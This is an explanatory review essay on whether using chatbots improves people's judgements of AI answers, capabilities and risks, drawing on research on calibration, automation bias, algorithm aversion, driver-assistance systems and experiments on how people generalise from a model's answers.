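# Does personal use of chatbots make people better judges of AI capabilities and risks?

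## What does it mean to judge AI well?

More than a billion people use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly through chatbots. A chatbot is a consumer product, such as ChatGPT, in which a person converses with a large language model. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they produce text, computer code and other output on request. Many people form their view of AI from using chatbots, and they rely on that view when they choose a career or answer a pollster's question about regulation. Whether using chatbots makes their view more accurate is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the view is about.

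Chatbots are only part of what AI companies build. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, with little human help. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Models also differ from products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, that ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface, web access and other software. A single product name can therefore refer to several systems, which developers keep changing after release.

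### Four judgements

Someone who calls AI "overrated" or "dangerous" could be making any of four judgements.

One part of judging AI well is judging whether a particular answer is right. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge has to decide whether to believe the reply. That question has a true answer, which they can look up.

Judging an AI system well partly means knowing which tasks it can do. A shop owner who has had good summaries of meeting notes from a chatbot may wonder whether to let it reply to customers' emails. Nobody can try every request, so people see a few answers and infer the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give the example of a model that answers college physics questions. People may expect it to manage elementary maths, but infer nothing about its knowledge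 of Japanese literature. This kind of inference is sensible with people but riskier with AI, because the abilities of AI systems are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

A student deciding whether to train as a translator needs to know what the most advanced systems can do. The free chatbot on her phone may be poor evidence of this, since it can lag well behind them.

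Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so people can misjudge either one. For example, a voter who hears that criminals could use AI to break into a hospital's computers may overestimate the likelihood of an attack but underestimate the damage it would do.

Being good at one of these judgements doesn't necessarily make someone good at another. A pharmacist who catches every wrong dose a chatbot gives her learns something about how reliable it is on doses, but very little about whether an unreleased model could find a flaw in the hospital's software.

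### Calibration and resolution

Psychologists can score judgements of this kind when people attach a confidence to them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, calls a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the judge gave them. For example, when a calibrated judge is 70% confident in each of many statements, about 70% of them turn out true. One error at that confidence doesn't show that a judge is poorly calibrated, because a person who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten.

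Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers, of which 14 are right. Anna is 90% sure of each one, but only 70% are right, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ben is 70% sure of each one, so he is perfectly calibrated, but he can't tell which six are wrong. He lacks resolution, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Carla is 90% sure of ten answers, nine of which are right, and 50% sure of the other ten, five of which are right. She is as well calibrated as Ben, and she also has resolution. If she checks the ten answers she doubts, she will find five of the six errors, while Ben would find three on average by checking ten at random.

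A common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages the result over all the answers. Lower is better. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a method, which they credit to Murphy, for splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + calibration error − resolution

Here *c* is the share of answers that are right, 0.7 in the example. The calibration error is the squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence level, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and *c*, averaged the same way.

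| Judge | Stated confidence | *c*(1 − *c*) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on all 20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% on all 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Carla | 90% on ten, 50% on ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Anna would have scored the same 0.25 by saying 50% every time. The first component is the same for all three people because it depends on how often the chatbot is right, not on how well they judge it.

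Most people resemble Anna. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks that researchers had studied by 1976. It was worse when people had to estimate a quantity. Asked for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, people gave ranges so narrow that 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. Weather forecasters were a notable exception. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and that all three groups get regular feedback on their judgements. That fits the idea that practice cures overconfidence, but the 1976 review found only a few studies in which people became somewhat better calibrated with practice, and none that established how much training, or what kind of feedback, it takes.

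Researchers can compute the scores only for claims that somebody eventually verifies, which limits their use for judgments about AI. Checking the answer to the rice question takes a minute, but checking a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe within twenty years may take twenty years. A single such forecast also provides almost no evidence of the forecaster's calibration.

### When experience teaches

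In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for spotting typhoid fever before other doctors could. He believed the disease showed on the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue with his fingers before predicting typhoid. His predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells this story to show how experience can mislead. In Hogarth's terms, a learning environment is kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful and ties each outcome to the judgement behind it. It is wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The doctor had plenty of feedback, but it was misleading. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) notes that people cannot learn from feedback they never receive, and that some feedback only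 makes them surer of a false belief.

The 2015 paper makes the idea more exact by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise. They may not match for a personnel manager who hires only applicants scoring above 10 on a test, because she never finds out how the rejected ones would have done. If the local university then lowers its standards, her past hires no longer resemble her new applicants, and she may not notice. Hogarth and colleagues point out that when such a mismatch is systematic, a larger sample might not help. Likewise, someone who spends a thousand hours using a chatbot for the same few tasks has experience of only those tasks.

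Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, largely agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an intuitive judgement deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Feeling certain is not enough. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

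This work suggests three conditions for learning to judge AI by using it. The sample must be representative, mistakes must become visible, and the thing being judged must stay the same. The grid below is a hypothesis about which of these conditions an ordinary chatbot user meets, and studies of actual users could show any cell to be wrong.

| Judgement | Representative sample? | Visible mistakes? | Holds still? |
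|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | Mostly, for the kinds of question the user often asks | Sometimes: soon with a spreadsheet formula, seldom with a claim about history | Roughly, between updates |
| Which tasks can this system do? | In part: the user sees only the tasks he or she tries | In part | In part: updates change the system, and one product may contain several models |
| What can the most advanced systems do? | No, unless the user has access to them | Seldom | No |
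| How likely and severe are the harms? | No: most users never meet the worst cases | Seldom: the harm may fall on other people, or come later | No |

Users' own behavior can also bias the evidence they see. Some accept answers without checking them, a habit known as automation bias, and so never learn which were wrong. Others give up too early. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly and so never discover that their bad impression was mistaken. For example, a user might get a useless answer about tax in 2024 and never ask again. People can learn about changes that follow a pattern visible in past years, such as the seasons, but a chatbot user would have to infer the pace and direction of AI progress from a handful of updates to one product.

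### Two rival claims

On one view, hands-on use corrects both hype and fear. People who have never used AI know it from advertisements, films and headlines, which favour the extraordinary. After a week of ordinary use, a person has probably seen a chatbot write a decent letter to a landlord and also invent a fact in fluent prose, which makes it harder to fully believe either the advertisements or the horror stories. There is some evidence that people notice quality in this way. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice less weight when the explanation that came with it contained hints that the advice might be poor. Defenders of hands-on use need only claim that it rules out the wilder beliefs.

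The opposing view is that use ties people's beliefs to a consumer product. In-Mind reports that people form beliefs about how these systems work quickly and with little effort, and that these beliefs can guide behaviour even when they are technically wrong. The beliefs also go out of date. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that many people had met AI in 2025 as "a ChatGPT-adjacent thing" and needed to look again as of that December, because agents had fundamentally changed. Someone who does not look again keeps the old belief and feels sure of it because it came from experience. A person whose chatbot fails at simple requests may conclude that all AI is weak and therefore harmless, while another who is impressed by a polished reply may credit the system with an understanding it does not have.

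Both claims could be true of different judgements. If the grid is right, using chatbots should help people most with checking answers and least with judging the frontier and the harms. The disagreement is over whether a user who has learned to distrust a chatbot's legal citations applies that lesson only where it fits, or also uses it to judge what AI can do and how much anyone should worry.

Comparing users with non-users can't show on its own whether using chatbots improves people's judgment, because the two groups may have differed from the start. This is called a selection effect. Suppose a survey found that daily users knew more about AI than people who had never tried it. Using the chatbot might have taught them, or they might already have known more because they were younger, better educated or keener on technology. The personnel manager has the reverse problem. When her high scorers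 perform well, she credits the test, but the excellent mentors they got after she hired them may explain some of their success. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a random half of a group access to a chatbot and comparing the halves afterwards. Following the same people before and after they start using AI is cheaper and also helps, though a year of news in the meantime may also have changed what they know.

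## Did experience make people better judges of earlier automation?

Long before chatbots, people worked with machines that were usually right. Pilots flew with autopilots, doctors used software that suggested diagnoses, and drivers bought cars that kept their distance from the car ahead. Decades of research show that these people quickly learned what a machine did but were much slower to learn when it would fail. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for at least a day without the crew stepping in.

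Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call this kind of error misuse, meaning that people rely on automation where they shouldn't. They call the opposite error, rejecting automation that would have helped, disuse. Few people fully understand a complex system, so trust guides how far they rely on it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They recommend trust that fits what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Like confidence, trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's ability, and has resolution when it rises and falls with that ability. A driver who leaves the speed to the car on an empty motorway but takes over at roadworks shows both calibration and resolution.

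In Lee and See's account, people base their trust in a system on its past performance, how it works and why its makers built it. Through everyday use, they learn mostly about its performance, and only about the part they notice.

### Why people stop checking

Suppose a pharmacy buys a machine that fills prescriptions and makes ten mistakes a year. At first a technician checks every bottle and finds all ten. But checking takes time and nearly every bottle is right, so she starts checking one in five and finds about two mistakes a year. The machine's error rate hasn't changed, but it seems to her to have improved, which is a reason to check even less. She will learn that it hasn't improved only if a mistake comes to light some other way, for example when a patient brings back the wrong pills.

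Psychologists call this slackening of attention complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both. Complacency appeared when people did several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Automation bias led people to fail to act because the system had not alerted them, or to follow its advice when it was wrong. Both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

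Skill at the task itself gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Their experience was in reading mammograms, not in using the product, which the researchers had simulated.

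Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers, who try to get through many tasks quickly, and asked them for judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Indifference can't fully explain the bias, because Dratsch's radiologists were doing the kind of work they do every day. But it may matter for chatbots, since someone asking a chatbot who directed a film has about as little at stake as those online workers.

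### Giving up on a better machine

People can also overreact to a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' files and forecast how well each applicant later did, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also forecast each applicant's percentile.

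The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

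The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90 to 97% larger in the two experiments where they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the experiments, the model did better for 610 (83%) of the 741 people who saw both its forecasts and a human's, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

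A loss of confidence in the model may explain this. In the first experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model perform. Watching a human make larger errors than the model significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments that tested this. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

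These participants had all three conditions for learning set out earlier. They saw a random sample of cases and found out the result each time, and the model never changed. They correctly learned that the model makes mistakes, but they still made a worse choice, because the right choice depended on whether it made fewer mistakes than they did. Good feedback may therefore not be enough when people hold machines to a higher standard than themselves.

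People who have not yet seen a machine fail often trust it more than a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst's results are compatible with this, since participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human. If trust starts high, how it changes depends on which mistakes people see. The pharmacy technician sees too few and grows complacent, while Dietvorst's participants saw many and abandoned the model, even though it forecast better than the human.

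### Drivers who get used to the car

Ordinary drivers learn to use driver assistance largely by trial and error, much as people learn to use chatbots. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Partial automation also steers to keep the car in its lane, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers*, followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Six times over six months, the drivers took the same test on what the system does and where it fails, for example with motorcycles riding at the edge of the lane. The drivers also rated their confidence in their answers on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a percentage.

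| Average score | Week 1 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Where it fails | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Whole test | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

The rise in confidence was highly significant, while the gains in knowledge could plausibly have been chance. Twelve of the 37 drivers finished with weak knowledge and high confidence. Their average score fell by 3.6 points from the first test, while their confidence rose by 18.5. Carney and colleagues sorted drivers by their final results, which exaggerates how differently the groups had learned, but a third of the drivers still ended up confident and poorly informed.

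Drivers may learn more from seeing the system fail than from spending more hours on the road. Carney and colleagues compared the new owners in their study with two groups from an earlier one. The owners understood the system better than people with almost no training, but not as well as people who had received a short, thorough introduction. *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, in ITS Digest, describes a later experiment in which drivers who had encountered rare situations that the system handles badly understood it better than those who had encountered only routine traffic.

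Drivers paid less attention with experience, even where their knowledge improved a little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied volunteers, ten of whom drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), by the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

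Another 14 volunteers, all new to partial automation, spent a month with a Tesla and drove just over 12,000 miles using its Autopilot system. If the car did not detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, followed by louder alarms if they did not respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations to the alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before nudging the wheel. The reminders gave them quick, regular feedback on their timing, but the feedback on inattention itself would have been a crash, and crashes almost never happened.

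Regular use doesn't guarantee that people understand a system's limits either. IIHS also surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three partial automation systems, none of which can drive the car by itself. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of people using Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey didn't include non-users, so it can't show that use caused these beliefs. The differences between brands suggest that other factors matter, including advertising, design and the kind of person who buys each car.

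Some evidence also points to good judgement. A study that AutoVision News describes in *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* found that drivers used driver-assistance features less in heavy traffic and bad weather, when the systems demand more care. Over the six to eight weeks of the study, though, the cars gave them more and more attention warnings. These studies are small, but they followed the same people over time, so differences between early adopters and everyone else can't explain the changes.

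### Experiments with language models

In studies of advice from language models, results depend a lot on whether people find out the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser running on GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

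The experiment that tested feedback most directly had 420 students. The adviser's first four answers were either all right or all wrong, and half the students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of (students' average confidence was 95%). Some students saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many of those who had a conversation instead ended up choosing the adviser's wrong answer.

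| Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a run of four wrong answers did not protect students, and the gap between 38% and 48% may be chance. Feedback taught them to doubt the bad adviser, but it also taught them to trust the good one, and two-thirds then gave up a correct answer on its advice. This is a stronger form of the technician's problem, because these students had checked the record on which they based their trust.

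In an earlier version of the experiment without feedback, students rated the accurate adviser as wrong less often than the inaccurate one, but they followed it no more. The students had brief conversations with a model instructed to persuade them, so the percentages don't show how often people follow wrong advice from ordinary chatbots. The difference between the feedback conditions is more informative because the researchers assigned students to them at random.

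Other experiments confirm that people can learn from quick, regular feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether a simulated AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. Participants watched the dots for one second, then saw the AI's choice and how confident it was. The colours were in fact equally common, and the researchers had set the AI to count as right half the time, so only the confidence score could help. Participants learned straight away whether they had judged correctly. When the confidence scores were a fair guide, the share of correct judgements rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. People also learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident. They had more trouble when the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that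 condition 44% failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *b* is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight the person gives to its stated confidence. After each round, people compare what they expected with what happened and adjust both numbers in proportion to the difference. If they never learn the outcome, they can't make this comparison, which fits the finding that trust did not depend on the adviser's record among students in the no-feedback condition.

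Motivation also matters, though it is hard to separate from feedback. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (PsyPost) describes an experiment with 450 people in which half received a small cash bonus and were told immediately whether they were right. That group rejected faulty AI advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still accepted most of it.

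Few experiments examine people's prior experience, and the best evidence comes from a military decision task rather than a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none. But the researchers measured people's background instead of assigning it, so the most experienced may have been more careful even before they gained that experience.

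### What carries over to chatbots

Complacency should carry over to chatbots, because it depends on how much effort checking takes and not on the kind of machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when a correction took extra effort. Participants with a favourable view of AI also made fewer corrections. Checking a chatbot's answer about the history of a treaty can take an hour, even though the answer arrives in seconds.

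Unlike an alarm or a dose calculator, a chatbot can argue for its advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. Jones and colleagues found that conversation swayed 42% of students, while a one-line hint naming the same answer swayed only 17%. Conversation also gave students reasons to weigh, so fluency may not explain the whole difference.

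Chatbots also have no fixed task. A driver can study a list of most of the situations in which cruise control fails, but nobody could write such a list for a chatbot that drafts contracts, plans holidays and explains tax rules. On the other hand, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out that people can keep some of a chatbot's advice and drop the rest. That might soften the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), showed that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

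Finally, chatbots change often, so users can't count on what they learned earlier. Software updates complicate learning in cars too. In another Volvo study, IIHS had to divide 29 drivers into three groups because updates had changed the lane-centring and attention reminders while it was under way. Dietvorst's participants rejected a model for the kind of mistake it would go on making, whereas a chatbot user may be avoiding one for mistakes it no longer makes.

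## Do people draw the right lessons from the answers they see?

Chatbot users see a few answers and infer how the system will do on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these inferences the human generalisation function. The function, written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing whether it got question *x′* right.

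### What people infer from one answer

To measure this function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The change between the two estimates is the lesson the person drew. The researchers did not name a specific model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and business to puzzles designed to be hard for models.

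In a pilot that paired questions at random, most answers did not change people's beliefs about how the model would do on the other question. For example, people rarely revise their view of a model's arithmetic after it correctly answers a question about a television sitcom. Such pairs reveal little about how people generalise, so the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. Because of this selection, the resulting 18,972 judgements overstate how often a single answer changes someone's mind.

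People's inferences were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues tested several predictors on 492 new pairs of questions, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A predictor given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT, which was also given the text of both questions, scored 0.81. Its predictions suggest that wrong answers affect people more than right ones. For randomly drawn pairs, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For instance, people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question barely change after a right answer to a basic question about colour, but they do change after a wrong one.

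People's inferences can be predictable and still be mistaken. People who saw a model solve a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic. But Llama-2, an open model from 2023, solved the first problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better, but a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, and it will get every single-variable calculus problem wrong.

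They then tested eight real models, with BERT standing in for people's beliefs. The score for each question depends on how much a mistake costs:

score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence that it will be right, and *α* is the weight the person puts on mistakes. The person should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers averaged each model's scores and divided by the best score possible for that model, so 1 means perfect expectations. The table shows three of the eight models.

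| Model | Use if at least 50% confident | Use if at least 90% confident | Use if at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B), a small open model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence.

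The reversal is small, though. When *α* is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The score also leaves out the fact that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes, so its users could still be better off overall. It is more troubling that, for all eight models, people would have been about 60% confident, on average, in wrong answers.

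### Judging AI by what people find hard

Part of the explanation may be that people expect AI to struggle where humans struggle. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and split it into two assumptions. One is that an AI, like a pupil sitting an exam, has a single level of ability in a subject. If so, getting a hard question right is strong evidence of high ability, and getting an easy one wrong is strong evidence of low ability. The other is that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI:

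perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for AI

The number *λ* runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges AI entirely by human standards.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the same problems to ChatGPT in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for the adults, including the easiest.

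Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right. But people overestimated its chances on the easiest problems, at around 90%, and underestimated them on the hardest, at 65%, when its true success rate was about the same for both.

The researchers then showed people ChatGPT's answer to a very easy or very hard problem and asked them to estimate again how it had done on another problem. Their results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised people's estimates about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest lowered estimates about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

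### One failure, two assumptions

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much these assumptions matter. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Maya thinks it equally likely that an AI is strong or weak at maths, and then she sees it fail an easy question. If she thinks of it as she would a person, she might put the chance of such a failure at 2% for a strong AI and 30% for a weak one. Her belief that it is strong then becomes

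(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.0625, or about 6%.

If she instead thinks that strong and weak AIs are equally likely to fail easy questions, the failure leaves her belief at 50%.

| What Maya sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Her belief that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question (human-style assumptions) | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Fails a hard question (human-style assumptions) | 60% | 90% | 40% |
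| Passes an easy question (human-style assumptions) | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails an easy question (equally likely either way) | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Under the human-style assumptions, the AI would need about eight right answers in a row on easy questions to bring Maya back to 50%. That fits the finding that wrong answers affect people more than right ones. It also suggests another possible explanation for algorithm aversion besides a double standard. A person may abandon a good system after one mistake because they reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption.

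Maya could avoid the error only by knowing how AI failures are distributed, and few users know this. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore do not call projection a bias. They argue that with so little information, it may be rational to start from how people perform. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned what AI can do task by task would avoid the false assumption but might learn more slowly.

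### What sixty rounds of feedback taught

People might drop the assumption after seeing enough answers. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who assigned each of 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where humans succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The other half were at high-school level, where humans succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had solved the problem, and earned a small bonus if it had. Finally, they chose between humans and the AI for ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

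The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. They gave 59 people "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 got a "black box", which the instructions described without any human traits.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best plan) | 55% | 73% |

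Even with immediate feedback over 60 rounds, 45% of the Morgan group did not choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts this kind of all-or-nothing choice. People who think a single ability determines performance on every problem, and who see the AI beat humans at hard ones, will conclude that it must beat them at easy ones too. The theory also predicts that people who give up on the AI can stay wrong about it indefinitely, which is called a hot stove effect.

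The improvement with the black box is less certain than it appears in the table. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which problems humans find hard, so they labelled the school level of each set in the second sample. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the first results. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but they were still less likely to use it for everything after the researchers adjusted for that.

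### Mistakes no person would make

People judge AI by human standards of difficulty, and they also judge its mistakes by whether a sensible person could have made them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a stock of questions with human-checked answers, and shows the answer to that match. When it goes wrong, it gives good advice on a different question.

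The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which parents had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one a more understandable mistake than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food are equally useless, but the baby food advice is much stranger because it isn't about car seats.

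In one study, 905 parents and expectant parents each saw five conversations. The first three were helpful and the same for everyone. The last two were failures, and 451 people saw understandable ones while 454 saw strange ones.

| Result | Understandable failures | Strange failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

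The failures lowered trust in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among people who saw the strange ones. Dewey is mostly accurate, and a strange mistake is weaker evidence against it than against a human adviser, because it doesn't group similar questions the way a person does. So parents who turned away from Dewey may have given up a useful source of advice.

The results on later use come from very few people, about 15 in one group and 6 in the other. The evidence for a difference in link choice is much stronger. Participants also saw mistakes that the researchers had chosen, whereas someone using Dewey at home would have seen mostly good answers.

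### Newer experiments

The models in these studies are old. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Vafa and colleagues tested models from the same period. The findings about people may stay accurate for longer, particularly those of Vafa and colleagues, whose survey named no model. But people's assumptions can also change as AI becomes more familiar.

Two experiments from 2026 extend this work using simulated AI, which let the researchers control exactly where it failed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts at drawing diagrams (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success.

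More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the failed diagrams mattered much less. People bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce bids by clearly more.

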